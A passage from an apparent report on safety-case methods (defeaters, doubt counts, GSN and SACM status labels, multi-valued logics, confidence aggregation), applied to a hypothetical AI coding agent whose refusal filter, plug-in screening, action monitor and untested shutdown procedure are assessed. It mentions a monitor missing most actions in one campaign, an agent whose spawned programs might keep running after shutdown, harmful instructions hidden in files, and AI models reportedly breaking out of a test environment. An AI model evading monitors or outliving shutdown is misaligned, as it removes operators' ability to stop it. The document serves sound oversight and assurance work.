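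Goodenough and colleagues recognised that doubts are unequal, and said in 2012 that they were still studying how to account for the differences. In later work they replied that developers would not list trivial doubts to take credit for eliminating them. That reply covers only deliberate padding, and the analysts who counted blocks and routes got different results even though both were honest.

Adding up the counts can hide a serious problem. For the four-block program, Goodenough and colleagues combine all the doubts about the claim into a grade of 4|8, made up of 3|4 for the blocks, 1|1 for the logic of the argument, and 0|3 for the test itself. The test's grade is 0|3 because nobody has checked whether the method of judging success was reliable, whether the results came from the current version, or whether the test ran the right blocks. If the results came from an old version, the three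 resolved doubts about the blocks would return. The total of 4|8 does not show that this one discovery would reduce it to 1|8.

A later proposal by Duan and colleagues, which Graydon also criticises, turns the two counts into a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability. The curve's average is the number of eliminated doubts divided by the total. The analyst with 1|2 gets a flat curve with an average of 0.5, the same as for a safeguard with no tests. The analyst with 3|4 gets an average of 0.75. The results differ only because the two analysts divided the program differently.

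Graydon's objection also applies to the grades in the table of safeguards, which use one list of challenges for four different claims. Language matters a great deal to a filter and probably very little to a shutdown procedure. A better list for the shutdown procedure would include an agent that is busy or has lost its network connection. With separate lists, grades of 2|4 for the filter and 1|4 for the shutdown procedure would not show which claim had better support. Only the ends of the scale mean the same thing on every list, where zero means no support and n|n means the claim survived every listed challenge. Grades are still useful for comparing two filters that went through the same tests in the same order.

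In 2016, Graydon did not rule out that a count of doubts could be useful, but he knew of no published study showing that it was, or that its benefits outweighed the risk of misleading people. He recommended giving the count a different name from Cohen's measure and warning readers that nobody had validated it.

### Looking at the doubts that remain

Goodenough and colleagues warned against comparing their grades directly. They pointed out that one source of doubt remains whether the program gets 1|2 or 3|4, and said people should look at that source.

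Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, apply this advice to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, which has a grade of 4|6. They say that the denominator "is not so interesting". The useful information is the two remaining doubts: the people who tried the keypad may have been unlike its real users, and they may have used it in unusual conditions. A manager who reads these doubts, and not just the grade, can decide whether to pay for another trial with, for example, tired nurses on a night shift.

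The number of remaining doubts is no more comparable than the grade, because people can split or merge those doubts too. "Nobody has tested the shutdown procedure" could be listed as one doubt or as four. For the coding agent, the company would do better to write out what is missing. The filter has not been tested in other languages, in long conversations or with tools. The shutdown procedure has not been tested at all. The screening does not exist, and this should be recorded separately because no further test will remove that gap.

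Any such list covers only what people have thought of. If the filter passed all four tests, its grade would be 4|4. If someone then asked about harmful instructions hidden in files that the agent reads, the grade would become 4|5, although neither the filter nor the evidence had changed. Goodenough and colleagues accept this, and say that most people find it disturbing at first. Cohen's lists were supposed to come from long experience of what had falsified similar claims. Developers of a new kind of AI system have little of that experience, so they have less reason to trust that their list is complete or in the right order.

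## Can safety be argued by eliminating doubts?

In eliminative argumentation, people build a safety case entirely around doubts. They write down every reason they can think of why a claim might be false or badly supported, then look for evidence that removes each one. Goodenough and colleagues developed the method from their work on counting doubts. The method can stop an untested claim from being counted as safe, but only if someone writes the doubt down and nobody dismisses it too easily.

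### Three kinds of defeater

The method borrows from the study of defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate it with an argument adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the conclusion (Harry renounced his citizenship). An *undermining* defeater challenges the evidence (Harry was born in London). An *undercutting* defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the conclusion. If Harry's parents were both foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, his birth there would not make him British, though he might have become British another way.

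The coding agent's refusal filter, which stopped all sixty test requests, could face a defeater of each kind:

| Kind | What it challenges | Example for the refusal filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim that the filter blocks harmful requests | A harmful request in Welsh gets through |
| Undermining | The evidence from the sixty tests | The testers used an older version of the filter |
| Undercutting | The step from the tests to the claim | Success with single English requests may not carry over to long conversations |

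If the rebutting defeater is true, the claim is false and the company has a known gap. If either of the other defeaters is true, the filter may still work, but the tests no longer show that it does, and part or all of the claim is unexamined. Goodenough and colleagues consider this difference irrelevant because they aim to eliminate every defeater. Their approach is enough for deciding whether to accept a claim, but the company also needs to know which kind of defeater it has to decide whether to repair the filter or test it again.

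### From a doubt to an "OK"

Goodenough and colleagues apply the method to the medical keypad whose markings are supposed to be unambiguous. They start with the doubt that expert reviewers might find markings that users could misread. A review that found none removes this doubt. They then doubt the review, since the reviewers may have looked at an out-of-date design or followed a poor process. They answer the doubt about the process by saying that the review followed accepted practice, and they stop there.

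Since someone can always raise another doubt, authors stop when a point seems so obvious that no further doubt is credible. In the keypad diagram, a shaded circle marks where they stop, and later diagrams use "OK" instead.

An "OK" may mean that someone checked the point, or only that nobody thought it needed checking. In the second case, "assumed OK" would be more accurate. Four of the six doubts about the keypad count as eliminated, but the diagram has no evidence for any of them. One has only a further claim beneath it, that the review followed accepted practice, and the other three have nothing. The records may have been left out because the keypad is only a short illustration, but in a real case a reader could not tell from such a diagram which doubts anyone had looked into.

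At this point, a doubt can be marked "OK" without anyone having checked it. Suppose the company's engineers doubt that the coding agent stops when an operator presses the button. They reason that the button ends the agent's process and that a program stops when its process ends, so they write "OK". But the agent may have started other programs that keep running, which only a drill would reveal. Engineers could have written "OK" beside "the test environment has no internet access" in the same way before Anthropic's models broke into real organisations. Authors could prevent this by writing beside each "OK" who checked the point and how, or that nobody did.

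A check that finds no errors can still leave many doubts. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) considers a software analysis that found no coding errors. The tools may be unable to detect some errors, engineers may have used them incorrectly or left out some of the code, and a human reviewer may have dismissed a real error as a false alarm. Even if engineers resolved all these doubts about the evidence, the software could still have timing errors or mistaken requirements, which this kind of analysis cannot find.

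An assurance argument can also include plans for evidence that is not yet available. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a Canadian air traffic control system, which has to detect when two aircraft are using the same identifying code. Simulations support the claim that it does, but they may not cover enough operating conditions. An analysis of their coverage would settle this but is not available. The example therefore includes rules that set confidence in the simulations' coverage to low without the analysis and high with it. The low rating limits confidence in the higher-level claims in the argument.

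The company could write similar rules for the shutdown procedure before anyone runs a drill. An inspection of the code might justify low confidence, and a successful drill on a busy agent might justify high confidence. If the company agrees on the rules beforehand, nobody can decide later that the inspection was enough.

### A separate argument about confidence

Answering every doubt inside the safety argument can make it hard to follow. Hawkins and colleagues worried that such an argument would be large and "often rambling", so in 2011 they proposed splitting it in two. As Goodenough and colleagues describe the proposal, the *safety argument* explains why the system is safe, and the *confidence argument* explains why anyone should believe the safety argument.

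Authors can attach a confidence argument to any inference, piece of evidence or piece of background information in the safety argument. For an inference, it has to establish three things:

- There is credible support for the inference.
- The authors have identified the gaps in their knowledge, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits.
- The gaps that remain are acceptable.

For the shutdown procedure, the safety case would have to list the missing drill as a gap and explain why the company can accept it. The reason might be that the agent has no access to anything valuable, or that operators can also cut its power. A reviewer can check either reason. By contrast, the Nimrod team classed the aircraft's fire hazard as "Tolerable" when nobody had properly assessed it.

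The US Food and Drug Administration recommends submitting a separate confidence argument, according to *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*. If the two arguments are separate, a board member who reads only the safety argument won't see the gaps in the case. Hawkins and colleagues accept that people writing a very large case may have time for confidence arguments only where the risk is greatest. In the rest of the case, if no gaps are listed, that may only mean that nobody looked for any.

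### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 keeps the usual positive argument, which runs from evidence to a claim of safety, and challenges it with doubts called defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how anyone who suspects a problem can attach a doubt to any part of the argument diagram, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Developers have to investigate it. If they show the doubt is unfounded, the original argument stands, and they can keep the doubt as a comment for later readers. If they confirm it, they must change the argument and perhaps the system. They can also accept it as a residual doubt if they can explain why it matters little.

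The aim is *indefeasible* confidence, which for Bloomfield and Rushby means confidence that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". It does not require certainty. A system built to survive two faults could still meet three, and the people writing the case can accept that possibility after considering how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that people make such judgements consciously and record them in the case.

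Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has just installed a light. The positive argument is that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine. A defeater challenges the assumption that these three points are enough, because any of the parts might work now and fail soon. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED removes the doubt about the bulb, but not about the switch or the wiring, so the top claim stays unsupported. The electrician learns that the original claim was too narrow and that the case needs a section on future failures.

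When someone attaches a doubt to a claim, even without evidence for the doubt, that claim becomes unsupported, and so do the claims that depend on it, up to the top-level claim. The doubt blocks the case until someone refutes or accepts it.

An untested claim could therefore get through when authors accept a defeater as a residual risk, because the analysis then treats the defeater as false, just as if they had refuted it. They have to justify accepting it by considering both likelihood and harm. They have no drills from which to estimate how likely the shutdown procedure is to fail. They could still justify accepting the defeater if a failed shutdown would do little harm, for example because operators had a tested way to cut the agent's power. Saying that they expect the procedure to work would not be a justification, because it only repeats the claim.

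### The untested shutdown procedure as an open defeater

Each safeguard in the coding agent's case has at least one defeater that blocks the top claim:

| Safeguard | Defeater | What the company knows about it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refusal filter | The tests covered only single requests in English | True | Narrow the claim or test more widely |
| B. Plug-in screening | The screening does not exist | True | Build it or withdraw the claim |
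| C. Action monitor | It caught only 5 of 50 actions in one campaign | True, but the cause is unknown | Find out what differed between the campaigns |
| D. Shutdown procedure | The agent may keep running after a shutdown command | Nothing, because nobody has tested it | Run a drill |

The method thus keeps D from counting towards acceptance, however well A performs. Readers can also use it to distinguish D from B, but only if they look at the defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a claim becomes unsupported both when a defeater is true and when its investigation is unfinished. The argument, and possibly the system, has to change if the defeater is true, while an unfinished investigation needs more work.

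The wording of the defeater matters too. If the company writes "nobody has tested the shutdown procedure", the statement is true, so the company would list D with B as a confirmed defeater, as if D also needed building. "The agent may keep running" is better because it describes a possible fault that nobody has confirmed or ruled out.

C needs a different response because its bad results count as evidence against the claim. Engineers can fix the system or narrow the claim. Goodenough adds that they can also show that the reported failures were not really failures, or accept lower confidence. The company cannot tell which of these options is right for the monitor until it knows why the two campaigns disagreed.

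A successful drill would remove the main doubt about D but raise new ones. The agent may have been idle during the drill, or the engineer may have relied on a "shutdown requested" message without checking that the agent had stopped. If the company lists these doubts beforehand, it can design the drill to address them.

Numerical ratings can miss all of this. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) lists the inability to account for defeaters as a limitation of quantitative methods. Diemert instead proposes Certus, a method in which assurance case authors express belief in phrases such as "very high belief" and can make it depend on whether a piece of evidence is available. The company could then withhold any favourable rating for the shutdown procedure until a drill report exists.

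### Should the whole case be negative?

People who use defeaters disagree about how much of an assurance case should consist of them. Those using eliminative argumentation try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe, while those using Assurance 2.0 argue that the system is safe and use defeaters mainly to test that argument.

The main reason to argue a negative case is to counter confirmation bias, since someone who starts from "this system is unsafe" has to look for the ways it could fail. Diemert and colleagues give the Nimrod safety case as an example of this bias. They argue that traditional diagrams do little to encourage doubt and provide no way to show residual risk.

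Bloomfield and colleagues agree about the danger but prefer a positive argument for the finished case. Their colleague Shankar says "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On this view, a reviewer needs to understand why the system is safe, and a long record of settled disputes makes that harder. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that reviewers may want to know which objections the developers considered, so their software, Clarissa, can show or hide the defeaters. They also let authors who prefer a negative argument write one, by attaching the exact opposite of a claim and refuting it.

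The two forms are logically nearly equivalent. A positive case for the coding agent would show that all four safeguards work, and a negative one would show that none of them fails. Both require evidence about the shutdown procedure, which the company doesn't have. The company must also show that its list is complete, because refuting every listed way to fail doesn't rule out an unlisted one. The practical question is which form leads people to find more problems.

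The software company BlackBerry QNX has used both approaches. Between 2010 and 2016 it used older methods to prepare six assurance cases for its operating system, all of which satisfied the auditors. For its 2018 certification it used eliminative induction, the principle behind eliminative argumentation, which it thought made the case "more honest". The company added that exposing weaknesses may not help someone who wants to get an inadequate product certified. The claim about honesty is one user's impression, and a comparison of how many faults each method uncovered would be stronger evidence.

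The two sides have also become more similar in practice. In the original form of eliminative argumentation, authors could not support a claim with subclaims, but Diemert and colleagues allow this because it helps them break a complex claim into manageable parts.

### Missing doubts and easy doubts

Clarissa treats every piece of evidence and every step of reasoning as sound unless someone attaches a defeater, so a doubt that nobody wrote down does not block the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this default so that anyone who objects has to record a reason.

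A claim with nothing beneath it counts as unsupported, so the default does not apply to it. If the claim that the shutdown procedure works had no evidence attached, it would block the case automatically. But suppose an engineer attaches a screenshot of the "shutdown requested" message. The claim can then pass if nobody questions the screenshot, because the software checks only that evidence is present and leaves people to judge how strong it is.

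Goodenough and colleagues, who defend eliminative argumentation, reply to this objection that listing defeaters is like listing hazards, which engineers also cannot do completely. They think the best anyone can do is identify as many as is reasonable and practicable. This is a fair defence when the method is compared with others, since a positive case can overlook the same things.

Diemert and colleagues suggest treating the possibility of missed doubts as a defeater in its own right. The team making the safety case then has to explain why it has probably identified all the doubts, perhaps because experienced people followed a systematic method. Any remaining doubt is reported to the decision-maker as a residual risk. This gives reviewers something to check, such as whether anyone on the team had ever operated a similar agent. But the same residual doubt will appear in every case, good or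 bad, and readers cannot learn from it what is missing. A board that reads "we may have overlooked something" in every report will probably stop paying attention to it.

Goodenough and colleagues also reply that people always stop looking for doubts at some point, whatever method they use, and that their method at least leaves the stopping point open to review. This holds when each "OK" comes with a reason, but is less convincing when no reason is given.

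The opposite problem is that some doubts are too easy to eliminate. The company could list three doubts about the shutdown button: that it is missing from the screen, that the manual doesn't mention it, and that operators lack permission to use it. An engineer could eliminate all three in ten minutes. If the fourth and last doubt were whether the agent actually stops, the procedure would get a grade of 3|4 without anyone running a drill.

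Assurance 2.0 guards well against a company padding its list of doubts with easy ones, because a single open doubt blocks the top claim however many others the company has eliminated. But if the company leaves the serious doubt off the list and includes only easy ones, the case will look both complete and thoroughly challenged.

### What a Defeater Card records

Both problems are easier to spot when authors have to explain each doubt in detail. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for doing so. They surveyed 46 papers on safety cases and related fields and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. The card arranges these under what, why, who, when, where and how, together with basic details such as a version number, a date and a status. A card for the shutdown procedure might read:

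| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Basic details | Version 1; open |
| What is in doubt, and how did the doubt arise? | The agent may keep running after a shutdown command. An engineer noticed that there were no test records |
| Why does it matter? | The case assumes that operators can halt the agent. If they cannot, a harmful action could continue |
| Who raised and reviewed it? | Two software testers, neither with experience of running live systems |
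| When could it happen? | When the agent is busy or has lost its network connection |
| Where does it apply? | The shutdown command and any programs the agent has started |
| How will the company deal with it? | Run a drill on a busy agent. The drill will not cover every task, so some risk will remain |

The card matters most when someone wants to dismiss a doubt. Gohar and colleagues require a rationale that a reviewer can check later. If the company dismisses a doubt because it has fixed the problem, it must describe the fix and its limits, say how reliable the supporting evidence is, and list the remaining risks. The card also has space for disagreements between reviewers and for rejected arguments. A reviewer would notice if an engineer closed the shutdown doubt with "OK", because most of these fields would be empty.

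One of their example cards, about a small drone that combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft, shows how the extra detail helps. The safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one, but combining badly calibrated sensors can make their shared errors worse. According to the card, this delayed evasive manoeuvres by more than 1.5 seconds in two of eight test flights, which violated a two-second limit. A delay of 1.6 seconds would not break that limit, so a reviewer can ask how the violation was determined. A reviewer could not question a card that read only "the sensors may not work" in this way. Gohar and colleagues found several defeaters in the literature that were nearly that vague.

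They have published fourteen cards but have not yet studied how well other people can use them. Filling in the cards also takes time, and a large safety case may have hundreds of doubts. They recommend starting with systems that one team builds and another maintains, because the second team cannot rely on memory to know why the first team dismissed a doubt.

Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that developers could still make a case look robust by leaving out serious doubts or choosing minor ones, which they call "defeater hacking". They suggest formal criteria for completeness, outside assessments, and automated searches of logs and past failures. Logs would not help with the shutdown procedure, because nobody has ever run it, but an outside assessor could notice that it had neither a test record nor a card.

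## Can status labels keep untested claims visible?

A status label is a word or symbol beside a claim in the argument diagram. A reader can scan hundreds of labels quickly, whereas a Defeater Card for a single doubt can fill a page. Whether labels expose an untested claim depends on which statuses a notation offers and who assigns them.

### Marks in Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used way to draw assurance cases, in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, now maintains it. In the current version, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle is a claim, a circle refers to a piece of evidence, and arrows show what supports what. Three other marks matter for untested claims:

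| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hollow diamond below a claim | The author has intentionally left the claim undeveloped |
| Oval with the letter A | An assumption, defined as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement" |
| Cross over a claim, a piece of evidence or an arrow | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated it |

In the coding agent's diagram, the untested shutdown procedure (D) would get a diamond and the missing plug-in screening (B) would get a cross. GSN has no mark for conflicting results, but an author can draw the action monitor's good campaign as support and use a dashed arrow to show its bad one as a challenge.

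SCSC warns that people can easily challenge evidence that is valid in itself when the problem is how the author used it. The refusal filter's sixty tests are genuine, but the inference from them to the claim that the filter blocks harmful requests in general is weak, so the cross belongs on the arrow between the tests and the claim.

The diamond is easy to lose. *Syntax in YAML*, a reference page for one GSN drawing tool, lists "undeveloped" as an optional setting that authors cannot use on an element with support beneath it. Attaching the "shutdown requested" screenshot to D would therefore remove its diamond, even though nobody has run a drill.

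### Statuses in the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes a common format that lets different software tools exchange assurance cases. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, a beta of version 2.4 came out in September 2026, but version 2.3, from October 2023, is still the approved one. In version 2.3, every claim has exactly one of six statuses:

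| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| asserted | The author states the claim and expects to support it (the default) |
| needsSupport | The author declares that the claim needs more evidence or argument |
| assumed | The author intentionally gives no support |
| axiomatic | The author declares the claim true as a starting point |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim |
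| asCited | The claim repeats, and relies on, a claim made elsewhere |

These statuses separate B, which is "defeated", from D, which should be "needsSupport". But D could also be "assumed", since both statuses fit a claim without evidence. An author uses "needsSupport" for a claim that still has to be supported and "assumed" for one they intend to leave unsupported. Emmet (2011), in *SACM — ARM*, objected that an early draft let authors apply both labels to the same claim, and OMG added a rule to prevent it.

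SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) calls claims that do not yet have evidence "aspirational". It warns that such claims can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" if the people gathering evidence look only for support. For the shutdown procedure, avoiding this means planning a drill that the procedure could fail.

The default status is a bigger problem. OMG explains that an asserted claim with nothing beneath it may belong to an unfinished argument. If the author never changes the default, D has the same status as A, the well-tested filter.

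Proposed changes for version 2.4 would solve part of this problem. OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*, a list of issues for the revision, says that the single list of statuses mixes unrelated ideas. For example, once a claim is "defeated", its status no longer shows whether it began as an assumption. OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, a draft annex, therefore keeps only "axiomatic", "assumed" and "asserted" in the list, and uses separate marks for defeat and the need for development.

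Another draft, OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel*, allows the entry for defeat to be "true", "false" or empty, where empty means that nobody has decided yet. The entry starts as "false", so D would be recorded as not defeated until someone remembered to clear the entry. Starting with an empty entry would be safer, because it would distinguish an unexamined claim from one that survived a challenge.

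### Three values and a test for each

GSN and SACM define what the labels mean but leave authors to decide when a claim has earned one. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, propose a stricter method with three values: true, false and uncertain. An assessor starts with the claims at the bottom of the argument and may call one true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. Strong knowledge has to meet all four of these criteria:

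| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Direction | The evidence consistently points one way, there is enough of it, it is representative, and people actively looked for counter-evidence |
| Interpretation | The meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and people have looked for biases and hidden assumptions |
| Source | The source is trusted and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without one has verified the evidence |
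| Method | People correctly applied recognised methods, or independent experts judged a new method appropriate |

If the knowledge is not strong, the assessor may still treat the claim as an assumption, but only if someone can reliably enforce it, or detect that it has become false and respond. If the developer can't do this, it must be reasonable to demand that somebody else do it. This is much stricter than in GSN or SACM, where an author can just declare an assumption. A claim that also fails this condition is uncertain, unless the assessor can break it down into claims that are easier to settle.

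Hafver and colleagues then carry the values up the argument, extending the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". In the usual version of three-valued logic, two subclaims combine like this:

| One subclaim | The other | Conclusion needs both ("and") | Either is enough ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Uncertain | Uncertain | True |
| True | False | False | True |
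| Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | False | False | Uncertain |
| False | False | False | False |

"Not" swaps true and false and leaves uncertain unchanged.

Hafver and colleagues add a rule for the justification of a step, the side-claim that explains why the subclaims support the conclusion. If the justification is true, the conclusion takes whatever value the subclaims give it. If the justification is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, regardless of the subclaims' values. Treating the justification as another subclaim under "and" would instead make the conclusion false whenever the justification is false. Hafver and colleagues' rule is better because a bad argument for a safeguard is not evidence that the safeguard fails.

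### The crack detector

The example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that it detects cracks as well as a human expert who inspects the structure up close. Nobody tests this claim directly. The argument replaces it with the claim that the tool finds cracks in a set of test images as well as experts looking at the same images.

Hafver and colleagues stipulate that the test results are clear and statistically valid, so this second claim is true. They also suppose that the test images resemble those the tool will process in use. They treat the claim that the photographs will cover at least the areas planned for physical inspection as an assumption, because the operator can control and check the coverage.

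Experts might still find more cracks by examining the structure itself than by looking at photographs. Nobody in the example has strong knowledge either way, so this doubt about the comparison is uncertain. That makes the justification for using the image test uncertain, and therefore the top claim too. A bigger image test would not help, because the tool could match the experts on every photograph and still miss cracks that are visible only in person. The assessor needs a comparison of experts' results from photographs with their results in person.

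The example illustrates the method but does not test it. Hafver and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried or validated it on real cases, so nobody knows whether two assessors would reach the same values, or how much work it would take to apply the criteria in a large case.

### The coding agent under three values

The refusal filter (A) is hard to label despite its perfect score. Sixty single requests in English don't represent all harmful requests, so the general claim is uncertain. A claim limited to single English requests could be true, but the other criteria would still apply. For example, if the company tested its own filter, it has a conflict of interest, and an independent party would need to verify the results.

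The screening claim (B) is false because the company knows that no screening exists. The monitor claim (C) is uncertain because its two campaigns point in opposite directions, so it fails the direction criterion. The shutdown claim (D) has no evidence. The company could treat it as an assumption only if it had a reliable way to notice a failed shutdown and respond, such as a tested power cut. Otherwise, D is uncertain.

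All four safeguards are necessary. If A is true for the narrowed claim, the top claim is currently false, because one false subclaim makes an "and" claim false. Once the company builds the screening and shows that it works, the top claim becomes uncertain. It stays uncertain after the engineers fix the monitor, and becomes true only after a convincing drill, provided the justification is also true. Until that drill, D does not count towards acceptance.

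However, the justification rule can hide a known gap. This step is justified only if every safeguard is necessary and the four together are enough. Suppose the company cannot show that they are enough, perhaps because nobody has considered harmful instructions hidden in files. Under the rule, the top claim is then uncertain, even though the missing screening makes it false whether or not the list of safeguards is complete. An assessor can avoid this by checking the two conditions separately, because the top claim can be marked false on the strength of the necessity condition alone.

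### Belnap's four values

A status label with three possible values separates D from A and B but groups it with C, even though D needs a first test and C needs an explanation.

Belnap's logic keeps them apart. Its four values answer two separate questions, whether anything in the record supports the claim and whether anything counts against it:

| Safeguard | Evidence for? | Evidence against? | Belnap value |
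|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refusal filter, for single English requests | Yes | No | True |
| B. Plug-in screening | No | Yes | False |
| C. Action monitor | Yes | Yes | Both |
| D. Shutdown procedure | No | No | Neither |

In Belnap's logic, "Both" means that a computer has been told that the monitor works and also that it does not. This is compatible with SACM's requirement that a claim cannot be true and false at once, because Belnap's values describe what the computer has been told, not whether the monitor works.

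The values need care when people combine them. When a conclusion needs every subclaim, there is evidence for it only if there is evidence for all of them, and evidence against it if there is evidence against any. The top claim for the coding agent then changes as follows:

| Stage | Three values | Belnap's four values |
|---|---|---|
| Now | False | False |
| The screening exists and works | Uncertain | False |
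| The monitor's conflict is also resolved in its favour | Uncertain | Neither |
| A convincing shutdown drill succeeds | True | True |

In the second row, no safeguard is simply false any longer, but "both" and "neither" surprisingly combine to give "false". This is because the monitor supplies evidence against the top claim, and without a drill the argument for that claim is incomplete. A board that saw only this value would look for a broken safeguard, when the company has one contradiction to explain and one test to run. In the third row, "neither" correctly shows that only missing evidence keeps the top claim from being supported. Belnap's values are therefore most useful when shown beside the individual claims.

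The labels also don't reflect the strength of the evidence. A filter that stopped 9,999 requests and missed one would be labelled "both", like the monitor, and a single drill run by an inexperienced engineer would be enough to label D "true". Hafver and colleagues' criteria could reduce the problem of weak evidence such as the drill. An assessor could apply their criteria for interpretation, source and method to each report before counting it as evidence. The assessor would leave out the requirement that all the evidence agree, since the label "both" exists to record disagreement. Repeated trials would still need an agreed failure rate above which the results count against the claim.

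GSN users can draw all four values with the existing marks: "true" as an arrow from evidence, "false" as a cross, "both" as support together with an unresolved challenge, and "neither" as a diamond.

### When everything is uncertain

A safety case for a real system may have hundreds of claims, and Hafver and colleagues say that any uncertain one makes the top claim uncertain. That is slightly too strong under the usual tables, because a false claim can make the top claim false, and an alternative route can make it true, even when another claim is uncertain. If operators can stop the agent either by the shutdown procedure or by a tested power cut, the claim that they can stop it is true even though D is uncertain. But where every claim is essential, the top label could stay the same from the first draft until the last test, so it would not show a board any progress.

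Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties, and that assessors who find one should refine the argument. This rule for acceptance is sound if assessors can narrow claims and control assumptions, but it does not help a company decide which of forty uncertain claims to work on first. The diamond symbol does not help either, because it looks the same beneath a claim about the user manual as beneath the claim that the agent stops.

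They do describe a numerical version that could show which uncertainties matter most:

P(conclusion) = P(subclaims) × P(justification) + 0.5 × (1 − P(justification))

The 0.5 stands for complete ignorance when the justification fails. If the crack detector's image results have a probability of 0.95 and the justification 0.5, the conclusion gets 0.725. Making the image results certain would raise it only to 0.75, while raising the justification to 0.9 would raise it to 0.905, so the comparison of experts would help more. Hafver and colleagues nevertheless warn against this version because its figures look more precise than the knowledge behind them. A reader who saw only 0.725 could not tell that half of the calculation rests on a number chosen to represent ignorance. OMG's draft changes for version 2.4 of SACM instead add weights for the strength of the links between parts of an argument,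 but these weights do not show how much harm an untested claim could cause.

### Who chooses the label

An accurate status label cannot keep an untested claim visible if someone can change the label without doing the work needed to justify the change. The Nimrod's fire hazard became "Tolerable" this way, and requiring a label for every claim would not have prevented it.

Software can assign some labels automatically. Emmet suggested in 2011 that a claim still needs support if it has none and is not an assumption. A tool that applied this rule would mark D without relying on the author. But it could not recognise worthless evidence, so adding the screenshot as evidence would remove this mark too.

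A person has to judge the evidence, preferably someone other than the author. OMG's draft for version 2.4 lets several assessors record their own verdicts on the same case, and treats the author's as only the first. An assessor can add a "Gap" for something missing, and can record whether a decision about defeat came from opinion, logic or a stated rule. Later verdicts override earlier ones, but the tool can keep the earlier ones. With this record, a reviewer of the Nimrod case could have seen the fire hazard change from "Open" to "Tolerable" and asked what assessment had justified the change. The draft makes this feature optional, so a company could adopt the new version of the standard and still let its authors judge their own claims.

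## What happens to an untested claim when confidence is combined?

A release decision is a single verdict on many claims, so people have devised rules for turning confidence in each claim into confidence in the whole. Suppose the coding agent had twenty safeguards, all of them essential. Nineteen have records like the refusal filter's, with sixty successes in sixty tests. The twentieth is the shutdown procedure (D), which nobody has tested. The rule of succession gives each of the nineteen a probability of 61/62, or 0.984, of working next time, and gives D 0.5. The total depends heavily on the rule for combining these figures:

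| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (19 × 61/62 + 1/2) ÷ 20 | 0.960 |
| Product | (61/62)¹⁹ × 1/2 | 0.367 |
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (19 × 1/62 + 1/2) | At least 0.194 |
| Range | Lowest and highest probability that all twenty work | 0 to 1 |

### What each rule calculates

The average would be the right figure if each harmful attempt met only one safeguard and was equally likely to meet any of the twenty, because it would then be the chance of stopping the next attempt. But the top claim requires all twenty safeguards to work, and the average does not measure the chance of that. D makes up only a twentieth of the average. If the company learned that the shutdown procedure never works, the average would fall to 0.935, and if it learned that the procedure always works, the average would rise to 0.985. A board that accepted any score above 0.93 would approve the agent in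 both cases.

The product is the chance that all twenty work, if they fail independently. It can't exceed 0.5 while D has a probability of 0.5, however good the other safeguards are. But an engineer could raise the product to 0.661 by entering 0.9 for D, without running a drill. The product also doesn't show which safeguards are in doubt. Twenty safeguards with a probability of 0.951 each would also produce 0.367, and the company would have to improve many of them. Here, testing D as thoroughly as the others, with equally good results, would nearly double the figure.

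The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't require independence. Doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The chance that at least one claim is false is never more than the sum of the separate doubts, so confidence that n claims are all true is at least:

max(0, c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ − (n − 1))

By the Fréchet lower bound, if confidence is 0.9 in one claim and 0.8 in another, confidence in both is at least 0.7. It is exactly 0.7 if the two claims are never false together, 0.72 if they are independent, and 0.8 if the first is false only when the second is. The bound holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues write in their 2025 paper on confidence that it assumes independence. It is therefore useful for safety cases, where the same team and budget may affect many claims at once.

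A range can be calculated without a prior for D. D's range is [0, 1], and because the other nineteen safeguards may never fail, the total has the same range. If a safeguard were missing, the total would be [0, 0]. The drawback is that the nineteen good records don't affect the result. If the company established that the shutdown procedure works, the sum-of-doubts rule would raise the lower end of the total to 0.387, using the lower probability of 0.968 for each of the other nineteen safeguards. With three-valued tables, one unknown can also decide the total, and the subjective-logic operators that Herd and colleagues use carry at least some of the uncertainty upwards.

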